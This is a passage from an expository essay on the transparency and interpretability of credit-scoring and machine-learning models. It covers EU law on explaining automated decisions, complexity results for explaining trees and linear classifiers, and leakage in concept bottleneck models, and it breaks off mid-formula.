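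The main example is a decision tree that has grown too large. A small tree is easy to understand for someone who knows how trees work and what the inputs mean. A tree with twelve yes-or-no questions along every path has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ leaves. Its owner can still print the whole tree, and each leaf is as exact as in a small one. But at ten seconds a leaf, reading it would take more than eleven hours, and nobody would remember the beginning by the end. A person can no longer understand the model unaided, even though all of it is open to inspection.

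An algorithm can restore some of the understanding without changing the tree. It can extract the few rules that matter for one group of cases, or compare two neighbouring leaves. If the applicant's leaf leads to a refusal and the one next to it to an approval, a different answer to the question that separates them would have got her the loan. She can then understand her own case, although she still can't follow the whole tree.

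Reasoning about an open model doesn't always make it understandable. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a short linear model whose inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that another program computed to represent something like a text or an image.

In this formula, the receiver belongs to the context, and transparency is a property of the model alone. Tomsett and colleagues similarly define transparency as how much information a system provides about its workings, and interpretability as how much of that information a person can take in and use. Humphreys and Fleisher instead define opacity and transparency relative to the receiver. This is mostly a disagreement about words, since all of them accept that people may not understand an open model. But the case for inherently transparent models depends on people understanding them, so a definition of transparency that requires only openness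 is too weak to support it.

Sokol and Vogt see a practical disadvantage in transparent models. Because such a model serves as its own explanation, everyone gets the same one, and it tends to suit people with the same training as the model's designers. Someone explaining a black box afterwards can instead choose a counterfactual for an applicant and a chart for an auditor. Designers of transparent models can reduce the disadvantage by adding an algorithm that extracts different statements for different people, as with the large tree.

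### Open to the owner and closed to the applicant

Rudin's definition of a black box covers both secret models and complicated ones, and Humphreys's definition of opacity can be divided in the same way. *Grounds for trust* (2019) replaces his phrase "does not know" with two conditions, lacking access to the steps and being unable to survey them. Either condition seems enough to make a model opaque to someone.

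Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, look for a way to give applicants who are refused credit true reasons while keeping the model secret. They worry about model extraction, in which a competitor submits many applications, collects the decisions and trains a copy of the model. Giving reasons makes this much easier, because each reason can reveal the outcome for a whole group of people. Lenders can't withhold the reasons, since American law entitles everyone who is refused credit to a specific explanation.

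The method works for models made of rules, where meeting any one rule is enough for a refusal. Suppose one rule refuses everybody with an income below $5,000. A 19-year-old applicant with an income of $4,000 could get exactly that as the reason. Instead, the lender tells him that it refused him because his income is below $5,000 and he is 20 or younger. This is also true in a sense, since the lender refuses everyone who meets both conditions. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation $e$ faithful if it contains every condition of some rule $r$ that the applicant meets, so that $r \subseteq e$. An algorithm then solves this problem:

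$$\min_{e \,\supseteq\, r} \;\; \text{number of cases in the lender's data that fit } e$$

The explanation may not exceed a set length, and every condition in it must be true of the applicant. Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 past applicants had incomes below $5,000, and 15 of those were 20 or younger. An explanation that cites both income and age reveals the outcome for those 15 instead of all 200. The lender also reuses an old explanation whenever it fits a new applicant, to avoid revealing anything new. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three strategies for copying a model and found that it protected the model effectively.

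This protection can mislead the applicant. His age had nothing to do with the refusal, but he could reasonably think that he should reapply when he turns 21, and the lender would refuse him again. Zhong and colleagues would warn applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that doesn't tell him that part of the stated reason is irrelevant. The method deliberately adds irrelevant conditions like those that long paths through a decision tree contain by accident. Such a model is transparent to the lender's staff, but the applicant gets a statement that is poor advice, even though it is faithful by the paper's definition.

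Zhong and colleagues defend the compromise by arguing that companies unable to protect readable models may keep using black boxes and unfaithful explanations. That is plausible, but it takes the companies' interest in secrecy for granted. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are much more suspicious of that interest. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for others can pursue their own interests instead, often because the others can't see what they are doing. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations making important decisions about people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. Secrecy may protect a valuable formula, but it can also hide bias, careless design and error.

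Organisations usually justify secrecy by saying that applicants would game the system or competitors would steal it. Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and gets somebody a result they don't deserve. An applicant who moves debt into a relative's name for a week is gaming the scorecard, but one who repays €2,000 to meet its debt limit is doing what a lender should want. Fear of gaming is therefore no reason to hide the limit from her.

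Cofone and Strandburg propose deciding what to disclose separately for each audience. Applicants, the general public and competitors use information for different purposes, so an organisation can tell some of them more than others, or show certain details only to an intermediary. It could begin with its error rates, which reveal little about the formula. If a lender wrongly refuses far more good borrowers in one social group than another, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that it must disclose more unless it can justify the difference. They admit that the audiences overlap. This limits the proposal, because a competitor can apply for a loan. But the need to keep details from competitors clearly doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator.

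### A refused phone contract

European data protection law already treats intelligibility as owed to a particular person. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

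The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should have told her. The expert's list amounted to a completed scorecard with instructions. It included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value would stay the same.

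The Court of Justice took a different approach in its ruling of 27 February 2025. It noted that the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish and Polish, and decided that these senses complement each other. It held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court adds in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

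Under the ruling, giving CK the formula would have ended the secrecy, but the agency would still have owed her an explanation she could follow. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, which matters here because the information given to the customer seemed to contradict the assessment. For the invented lender, compliance might depend on the form of the explanation. Sending an applicant only $S = 3m + 2d + a$ would probably fail, while sending the card with her own answers and points filled in would probably pass, although both describe the same function.

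Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would compromise a company's trade secrets, but the Court also held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore see more of the model than the applicant does, and can check the company's account on the applicant's behalf. This resembles the disclosure through intermediaries that Cofone and Strandburg recommend.

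### Two audiences in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, and the organisations that use them, called deployers. Under Article 13, providers must make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Under Article 86, people harmed by certain decisions can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when a human makes the decision based on the system's output, unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that providers don't have to answer such requests. A bank that buys a credit model must therefore understand it well enough to explain it to somebody who knows far less about it, and it can't do that if the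 provider's instructions make sense only to engineers.

These rights are not yet fully in force. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that one group of rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 13 belongs to this group. The listed systems include those that assess creditworthiness, according to another firm, COBALT, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

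Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed. A refused applicant therefore probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027, whereas the GDPR right is available now. The Act's "transparency obligations", which took effect in August 2026, mostly don't concern explanations of decisions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they require companies to inform users about certain AI systems and mark AI-generated content.

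### Does this make transparency subjective?

A scorecard can be transparent to one person and opaque to another without transparency being a matter of opinion. Similarly, some people can read a Finnish newspaper and others can't, and a teacher can find out who can by asking them what an article says. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn, however, that understanding is hard to measure objectively, while a model's parameters are easy to count.

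Understanding a model can be tested in a similar way. Fleisher ties understanding to the ability to use an explanation, and distinguishes it from the feeling of having understood. Suppose we ask the applicant with 6 points whether paying off his debt would get him the loan. The lender would still refuse him, so if he says yes, he has misunderstood the card, however clear it seemed to him. Such a test is better than asking people whether they feel they understand, because the data scientists who rated their understanding highly still overlooked most of the planted errors.

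Understanding can also be taught, which is one reason Humphreys's definition includes a time. A clerk who can't use a card on Monday may use the same card perfectly on Tuesday after an hour's training. Sokol and Vogt cite psychological research suggesting that people who see the same information repeatedly learn to group it into larger units and recall each unit as a whole. A model that overwhelms a newcomer may therefore be manageable for someone who has used it for a year.

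The amount of teaching people need to follow a model varies, and researchers could measure it. An hour might be enough for the scorecard, while a logistic regression might require a course in statistics. No course would enable anyone to follow a billion-parameter network weight by weight. These differences depend on human memory and patience, but not on anyone's opinion of the models.

Zednik acknowledges that people with the same role differ in background and training. If a test shows that nine clerks out of ten can use the card, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to call it transparent to clerks. Driving examiners also have to set a pass mark, but whether a driver reaches it is a matter of fact.

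Calling a model transparent also requires deciding whether the company should explain it simply or the audience should learn enough to understand it. A lender's model might be transparent to any applicant willing to study statistics for a term, but that wouldn't help an applicant who has a month to appeal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union put the burden on the company, which should find simple ways to tell people the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it.

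## Transparent for what purpose?

How transparent a model is depends on the explanation goal, meaning what the receiver wants to be able to do, as well as on the receiver. An applicant who is refused a loan may first want to know what would have got her approved. Later she may want to challenge the decision, or to understand why people default at all. She can answer the first question completely from the lender's scorecard but can learn almost nothing from it about the last, even if neither the scorecard nor her ability to read it has changed.

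### Choosing an explanation for a goal

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, builds a general theory on this dependence. It starts from the principle of rational inquiry that people who want to know something should adopt a method if and only if it helps them to know it. Buchholz divides every request for an explanation into four parts. The topic is what somebody wants explained, such as a single decision or the model's internal workings. The stakeholder is the person who receives the explanation, the goal is what they want it for, and the instrument is the method that produces it. The topic, stakeholder and goal together determine which instruments are suitable.

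Theories that consider only the stakeholder are incomplete, because the same person can need different explanations for different goals. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant with an interest in machine learning, who asks both why the bank refused her and how its system works inside. She has one role but needs two explanations. Whether an instrument is suitable can also depend on the goal. Buchholz accepts that a counterfactual explanation can help an applicant identify and contest a bad decision. It is less reliable as advice on getting a better one, because the recommended change may affect other things in her life that the model also uses.

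Buchholz complains that European law demanded transparency without saying precisely what people should be able to do with it. The Court of Justice has since partly addressed this by linking the GDPR's right to information to people's ability to contest decisions.

The theory covers methods for explaining black boxes, and a footnote sets aside models built to be interpretable from the start. But the theory extends to these models too, because their developers also choose how to explain them. A developer makes one such choice by building a scorecard instead of a tree, and can make another when deciding how to display it. The invented lender's rule, for example, can appear as a column of points or as a tree. These are two instruments for explaining one function, and they suit different goals because each makes different facts easy to see. The main difference between explaining black boxes and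 transparent models is timing. A lender with a black box can wait until an applicant says what she wants and then pick an explanation, whereas the designer of a transparent model has to guess in advance what everybody will want.

### Different goals need different information

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, deny that intelligibility is a property of a model alone. They argue that it has value only if it helps people achieve their goals, and that someone who can achieve all her goals with a black box has no reason to ask for anything else. They sort people into three groups by goal rather than by job, and find that each group needs different information.

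People affected by a system can at most change the inputs, so they need to know which changes would alter the output. Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works. Engineers who want to improve it need to know the processes that produce its outputs, including the training data and any later adjustments. The hypothetical lender's scorecard gives the people affected everything they need, but a user can't tell from it whether it works for small businesses as well as for private customers, and an engineer can't tell where the points came from.

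The argument about value doesn't prove that intelligibility itself depends on goals. Whether a ladder is tall enough depends on the job, but its height doesn't. The stronger part of the argument is that the three groups need different information, and a model can supply one kind without the others. Zhou and Danks think deep neural networks almost never give engineers what they need, but that people can submit test cases to find out which inputs make a difference. For an applicant who only wants to know whether €2,000 less debt would be enough, a network she can query is as good as a scorecard.

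Zhou and Danks also accept the surprising consequence that a false statement can make a system more intelligible. Suppose the lender tells customers to keep their debt below a third of their income. The real limit is 40%, but the false one is easier to remember, and anyone who keeps to it will also keep to the real one. The false limit works well for planning but would do harm in a dispute. If the lender wrongly gave a customer 2 points for debt at 38% of income, the customer would think the lender was right. Whether the simplification helps therefore depends on the goal, even for the same customer.

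Zednik distinguishes goals by the questions people ask, adapting a scheme that David Marr devised for explaining human vision. "What" questions are about which output the system gives for each input, and "how" questions are about the steps in between. "Where" questions are about which physical parts carry out those steps, and can matter to someone who wants to know which country's law protects her data. "Why" questions are about how the system's behaviour corresponds to something in the world, such as a real link between income and repayment. Zednik writes that to answer them, people have to look at the environment in which the system learned and works, instead of inside the system.

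An engineer may know what a neural network does for thousands of inputs without understanding how it does it. Anyone who adds up the points on a scorecard can see both what it does and how, which is a large part of what makes it seem so transparent. A scorecard has no similar advantage for "why" questions, because their answers depend on facts about borrowers, not about the card.

### One scorecard, five goals

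The applicant with 5 points, 3 for a missed payment and 2 for high debt, needs fewer than 4 to get the loan. In this example, she is good with figures and knows exactly how the lender defines each term, so only her goal varies.

Her first goal is to predict decisions, and the card is all she needs. She can work out her own result and that of anyone else who tells her their three answers.

Next, she wants to find out what to change. Repaying €2,000 would bring her score down to 3, and waiting until the missed payment is more than a year old would bring it down to 2. But suppose she gets the €2,000 by closing her old account and then opens a new one for her salary. She loses 2 points for the debt and gains 1 for the young account, so she has 4 points and the lender refuses her again. Buchholz describes this difficulty with counterfactual explanations. A letter saying that she would have got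 the loan with €2,000 less debt would be true, but it would not warn her about the account. If she can see the whole card, she can check her plan before carrying it out. The card serves this goal well too, as long as the lender doesn't change it before she reapplies.

Her third goal is to contest the decision, and the card helps only in part. If the missed payment is an error, she can show that correcting it would bring her score down to 2 and get her the loan. She can also see that an error about the age of her account isn't worth disputing on its own, since it added no points to her score and she would still be refused. But she may want to argue that the rule itself is unreasonable, perhaps because one late payment shouldn't count for more than heavy debt. She can see from the card what to object to, but to win the argument she needs records of how past borrowers with late payments went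 on to repay.

Knowing exactly what to object to is still valuable. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) points out that nobody can verify some outputs, such as the claim that a certain person is the best candidate for a job. People can only debate which considerations should count. A refused loan is similar, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Robbins argues that post-hoc explanations don't help with such ethical questions, because people can't check whether the explanations report the real considerations. His paper sets aside inherently explainable models, but the same reasoning supports them, since a scorecard lists the considerations exactly.

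Her fourth goal is to check for discrimination. She can see that the card has no question about sex or place of birth, which rules out the most direct kind. To rule out other kinds, she needs data. Imagine 100 applicants born abroad and 100 born in the country, all with a missed payment and low debt, so the age of the account decides whether each is refused. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second have young accounts, the lender refuses 80 people born abroad and 20 born in the country. The card would look the same if it led to 20 refusals in each group. She would also need repayment records to find out whether a young account predicts default equally well in both groups, and the lender has no such records for the people it refused.

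Finally, she wants to learn what causes people to default, and the card could easily mislead her. Zhou and Danks note that changing a symptom in a medical system's input can change the diagnosis, although treating the symptom won't cure the disease. Missed payments may be such a symptom, if losing a job leads first to a late payment and later to default. If the lender introduced automatic payments and nobody ever paid late again, no applicant could score more than 3, so the lender would approve everybody. But people would still lose their jobs and might default as often as before. An input can also have weight only because it corrects for another input, as suppressor variables do.

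A black box may even be better for this last goal. Robbins grants that an explanation can be useful to researchers without matching the model exactly, because it can suggest something to test, such as an unexpected sign of skin cancer. A network trained on 200 facts about each borrower, with a rough explanation, could point to a cause that nobody had suspected, while the scorecard can only point to the three things somebody chose to put on it.

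### Does an explanation create trust?

People often give trust as a reason for making models explainable. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, find the same argument in many papers: a model lacks some quality, such as explainability or interpretability, an explanation method supplies it, and trust is supposed to follow. They object that papers rarely define the quality clearly or show that it leads to trust.

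In their reconstruction, the people who use a model explain it to the people its decisions affect, who accept the explanation as a justification and therefore trust the model. But an explanation is not enough to create trust, because people can understand a justification and still reject it. It is not necessary either, because people can trust a system without an explanation if it has worked well or if they trust whoever recommends it.

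The objection applies equally to transparent models. An applicant who discovers that a bank's typing error lowered her score by 3 points has less reason to trust the lender, although she understands the card perfectly. In the apartment experiments, seeing the short formula made people only slightly more confident in the model.

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge separates the immediate aim of explaining a model from the ultimate aim behind it. Boge replies to Buchholz that the ultimate aim depends more on the setting in which people use the model than on the individual stakeholder, and that it may have nothing to do with explanation. In one example, a conference audience was asked to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot whose workings nobody knows, with a 2% risk. All but one preferred the human. The ultimate aim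 in medicine is to save lives, and an explanation might serve it by persuading patients to accept the safer surgeon. This is plausible, but Renftle and colleagues want researchers to demonstrate such links, and the audience's answers don't show that an explanation would have changed anyone's mind.

Renftle and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can serve a more modest aim, helping to represent a model as a simple function of inputs that people understand. They imagine a spam filter user who asks how the filter identifies spam and what distinguishes spam from other email. The methods can help with the first question, but the second is about email, not the filter. A scorecard is already a simple function of familiar inputs, so it meets the modest aim without an explanation method. If its makers also promise trust or fairness, they need separate evidence.

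### Three questions for a computer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves a mathematical version of the claim that transparency depends on the question. It compares types of model by how much work a computer must do to answer questions about them. The models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, like the lender's card with its threshold. The applicant with 6 points, who has a missed payment, high debt and a young account, can illustrate the paper's three main questions.

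- How few answers would have to change to reverse the decision? For him it is one, because without the missed payment he would have 3 points.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, the fewest answers that guarantee his refusal? It contains two answers, such as the missed payment and the high debt.
- If some answers are fixed, how many of the possible inputs lead to a given output? Of the four inputs that include a missed payment, three lead to a refusal.

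With three inputs, anyone can work this out by hand. Complexity theory is the study of how fast the work grows as models get larger. A problem is in the class P, or polynomial time, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its cube. For a size of 60, the cube is 216,000 steps. Trying every combination of 60 yes-or-no answers takes $2^{60}$ steps, which would take a computer 36 years at a billion steps a second.

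A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, if somebody claims that changing two answers would reverse a decision, the computer can change them and check whether it does. In coNP, the computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no", such as an input showing that a supposed sufficient reason isn't sufficient. The hardest problems in these classes are called complete. If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can solve every case of a complete problem in polynomial time. $\Sigma_2^P$ and #P are probably harder still. In $\Sigma_2^P$, even checking a proposed answer can require solving a coNP problem, and #P contains problems of counting solutions instead of finding one.

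Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class for the first type. The results for the three questions are:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
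| Count of inputs | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear classifiers, which fits their reputation. But the order of trees and linear classifiers reverses between the second question and the third, so neither is always the more interpretable.

Short reasons are easy to find in a linear classifier because every answer has a fixed number of points. To explain a refusal by the lender's card, a computer sorts the applicant's answers by points and keeps the largest until they reach the threshold. Answers in a tree can't be ranked this way, because an answer can matter on one path and not on another. The computer can delete unnecessary answers one at a time until no more can be removed, but a different set of answers may give a shorter reason. Suppose a tree refuses anyone who is bankrupt, and also anyone with both a missed payment and high debt.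 If all three are true of an applicant and the computer deletes the bankruptcy first, it has to keep the other two, although the bankruptcy alone would have been enough. To be sure of finding the shortest reason, it may have to try an enormous number of sets of answers.

Counting is easy for trees because each leaf covers a known share of the inputs. In the tree for the lender's rule, the path with a missed payment and high debt leaves the account's age open, so it covers two of the eight inputs. The path with a missed payment, low debt and a young account covers one, which makes three refusals. For a linear classifier, counting is as hard as the knapsack problem of counting how many selections from a set of objects stay within a weight limit.

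The difficulty disappears if the points are small whole numbers. A computer can then go through the questions one by one and record how many combinations of answers lead to each total. With 30 questions worth up to 5 points each, there are about a billion combinations but only 151 possible totals, so about 4,500 additions are enough. The hardness result therefore doesn't apply to a typical scorecard. Rounding the weights makes a card easier for computers to analyse as well as for people to add up. Even with unrounded weights, a computer can quickly approximate the count well. Barceló and colleagues show that this is probably impossible for neural networks in general.

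### Explaining one decision or all of them

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found another reversal. Finding the smallest set of inputs that determines a single decision is easier for linear classifiers than for trees. But finding the smallest set that determines the output in every possible case is in P for trees and coNP-complete for linear classifiers.

This is surprising, because the inputs that a linear classifier uses seem to be obvious from its weights. But an input can have points and still never matter. If the lender raised its threshold from 4 to 5, it would refuse only people with both a missed payment and high debt. A young account would still cost a point, but that point could never change a decision. In general, if a question is worth $w$ points and the threshold is $T$, the question matters only if the points for the other answers can add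 up to a total in this range:

$$T - w \;\le\; \text{total of the other points} \;<\; T$$

With a threshold of 5, the account question never matters, because it could change the result only if the other two totaled exactly 4, and their possible totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Checking every possible total is quick with the small whole numbers on a normal card, but can take a very long time if a model has many inputs and large weights. In a tree, a computer can compare the leaves in pairs. An input matters if two leaves with different outputs have paths that conflict only on that input. A computer can easily check the roughly 8.4 million pairs in a tree with 4,096 leaves, which are too many for a person.

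An auditor could use such a test to check that a protected input, such as sex, never affects a decision. A model that passes could still discriminate indirectly through other inputs.

Bassan and colleagues also prove that the smallest set for the whole model is unique, while a single decision can have an exponential number of smallest reasons. If a lender refuses anyone who scores 10 or more on a card with twenty one-point questions, and an applicant answers yes to all of them, any ten of her answers guarantee the refusal. That gives 184,756 equally short reasons, all of them true, and the lender can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. If she wants to reapply, the lender should probably mention answers that she can change, and if she wants to contest the decision, it should mention those that might be wrong.

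### Several models at once

Combining simple models can make them much harder to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. With only two linear classifiers, finding the smallest change that alters the output is NP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, as it is for neural networks. The proof for two classifiers uses the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. One linear classifier can test whether a sum is at least that total and another whether it is at most that total, so the two together can express the problem.

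Trees combine more easily. If the number of trees is fixed, most of the questions can still be answered in polynomial time, because every input ends in one leaf of each tree and a computer can check every combination of leaves. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations, but a hundred such trees have $10^{100}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This helps when a computer has to produce the explanations, but people who want to read the trees themselves may well prefer shallow ones.

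*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how hard it is to compute explanations for additive models depends on the kind of input and the kind of curve. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all separately and quickly find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason. If the inputs are continuous, both tasks stay easy for smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces but become hard when each curve comes from a neural network. Developers can often avoid this difficulty by dividing continuous inputs into a few ranges, as many already do. The analysis covers curves for single inputs, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) covers models with interactions.

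Even for one additive model, SHAP can be easy or hard to compute depending on what somebody wants to explain. SHAP reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected output. For a predicted quantity, such as a score, the computation is fast if each input has only a few possible values. For a yes-or-no decision based on the same score, it is #P-complete, because the threshold means that the inputs no longer contribute separately. The lender's card shows how different the answers can be. These are the values for the applicant with 6 points, assuming that half of all applicants answer yes to each question, independently of the others:

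| His answer | Points | SHAP value for the score | SHAP value for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| High debt | 2 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Young account | 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Debt is worth twice as many points as a young account, but the two are interchangeable in the decision, since either is enough for a refusal when there is also a missed payment. Even on a card with only three questions, someone who read the points as a measure of how much each factor matters for getting a loan would be wrong about these two.

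### What hardness means for a model of ordinary size

These theorems describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they imply little about small models. A scorecard with twenty yes-or-no questions has about a million possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. The theorems also concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every fast algorithm fails on some large models, even if the models people build are much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Researchers often translate such problems into logic and give them to general-purpose solvers, an approach Bassan and colleagues mention for tree ensembles.

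A task that is easy for a computer may be impossible for a person. Counting the inputs that lead to a refusal takes polynomial time for decision trees, so a computer can do it even for a tree with a million leaves, which nobody could read. Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete for trees in general, but anyone can do it for a tree with four leaves. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they note that most definitions refer to humans.

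The questions are also somewhat artificial. The count treats every combination of answers as equally relevant, including those that never occur, such as a ten-year-old with a twenty-year-old bank account. *Hard to Explain* (2024) redefines the questions to exclude unrealistic inputs. The smallest change can also be unrealistic. For the applicant with 6 points, it is to have no missed payment, but he can't undo one he has already missed.

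The results show that no ranking of trees and linear classifiers can hold for every question. Unlike most claims about interpretability, this finding doesn't depend on opinion or on a particular group of test subjects. Developers can also use the results to decide which explanations to promise. For example, a lender with a very large tree can't be sure of finding the shortest reason for every refusal in a reasonable time, but it can always quickly find a reason with nothing unnecessary in it, which is probably all an applicant needs.

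## Can a large neural network be built to be transparent?

Developers can't replace a neural network with a scorecard for images and language, so some try to make the network itself readable. One method makes the network base its predictions on named variables. Another removes nearly all its connections so that people can trace the rest. Each method makes part of the network easier to follow for a particular kind of reader.

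### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named variables that every prediction has to pass through. In a bird classifier, the first part of the network, $g$, turns a photograph into estimates of whether the bird has black wings, whether it is medium-sized and so on. The second part, $f$, predicts the species from those estimates alone:

$$\text{photograph } x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \text{concepts } c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \text{species } y$$

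Developers need photographs with two kinds of label, one for the concepts and one for the species. The concept loss grows when the estimates differ from the concept labels, and the task loss grows when the predicted species is wrong. Joint training minimises both at once:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the concepts. Developers can also train the two parts independently, giving $f$ the correct concept values during training instead of the estimates from $g$.

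If $f$ is linear, people can read it like a scorecard that adds up points for each concept, but the network that predicts the concepts is still a black box. The design suits an expert who wants to correct the model. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present", and $f$ then recalculates the diagnosis.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept's value can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network has to tell zebras from tigers, and one of its concepts is "striped". Both animals are striped, so the true value of the concept doesn't help. But if the network outputs 0.98 for every zebra and 0.95 for every tiger, $f$ can separate them perfectly by checking whether the value is above 0.965. A person reading either value would conclude only that the animal has stripes. Joint training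 encourages leakage because this small difference in values barely changes the concept loss but greatly reduces the task loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual definition. A concept leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the concept's true value, $\hat{C}_i$ is the network's version of it and $Y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. If zebras and tigers are equally common, the right side is 0 bits and the left side is 1 bit. A concept can also leak information about another concept.

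Leakage doesn't make predictions worse, so accuracy figures won't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". To detect leakage, the paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the network's values. If the second does better, the network's values must contain extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) develops a measure based on information theory and tests it mainly on artificial data.

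Rounding every concept to yes or no would stop the leak in the zebra example. Many designers instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, which makes predictions more accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these richer concepts tend to leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also reports more leakage from richer concepts, though its scores come from a single training run of each design. A plain bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.05, and two designs with richer concepts had 0.10 and 0.11. A fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts at all.

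Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because experts can rarely list every concept that a task requires. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 named concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed variables identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as accurately. It also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised errors that remained after all the named concepts were corrected. Some leaky models without this training hardly responded. On average, the strict and leaky models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, about as many as two runs of the strict model shared.

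Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, a strict model explains no more than a leaky one, since neither can explain its predictions fully. This seems wrong, because a person can still work out from the strict model's concept values why it gave its answer, even if those values can't account for the bird's species. In the leaky model, part of the reason lies in 500 unnamed variables. The leaky model is the better choice for a birdwatcher who wants accurate suggestions and a way to correct them, but not for an examiner who has to check every ground for a decision.

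### A language model with 33,000 labelled concepts

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey attempts to build similar structure into language models. They call a design intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. They distinguish five principles:

- functional transparency, which means using operations with a clear mathematical meaning
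- concept alignment, which ties internal variables to human concepts
- representational decomposability, which keeps different kinds of information apart
- explicit modularisation, which divides the model into separate modules
- latent sparsity, which leaves most of the model inactive or unconnected

Some designs let information bypass the interpretable parts to preserve performance. The survey still counts these as intrinsic, though less faithful.

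Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies concept alignment on a large scale and includes such a bypass. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Like other language models, the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its layers produce a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the token and its context. An output layer then turns $h$ into a score, called a logit, for each of about 100,000 possible tokens. A higher logit means that the token is more probable.

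Steerling divides the hidden state into three parts before it reaches the output layer:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{labelled concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{discovered concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

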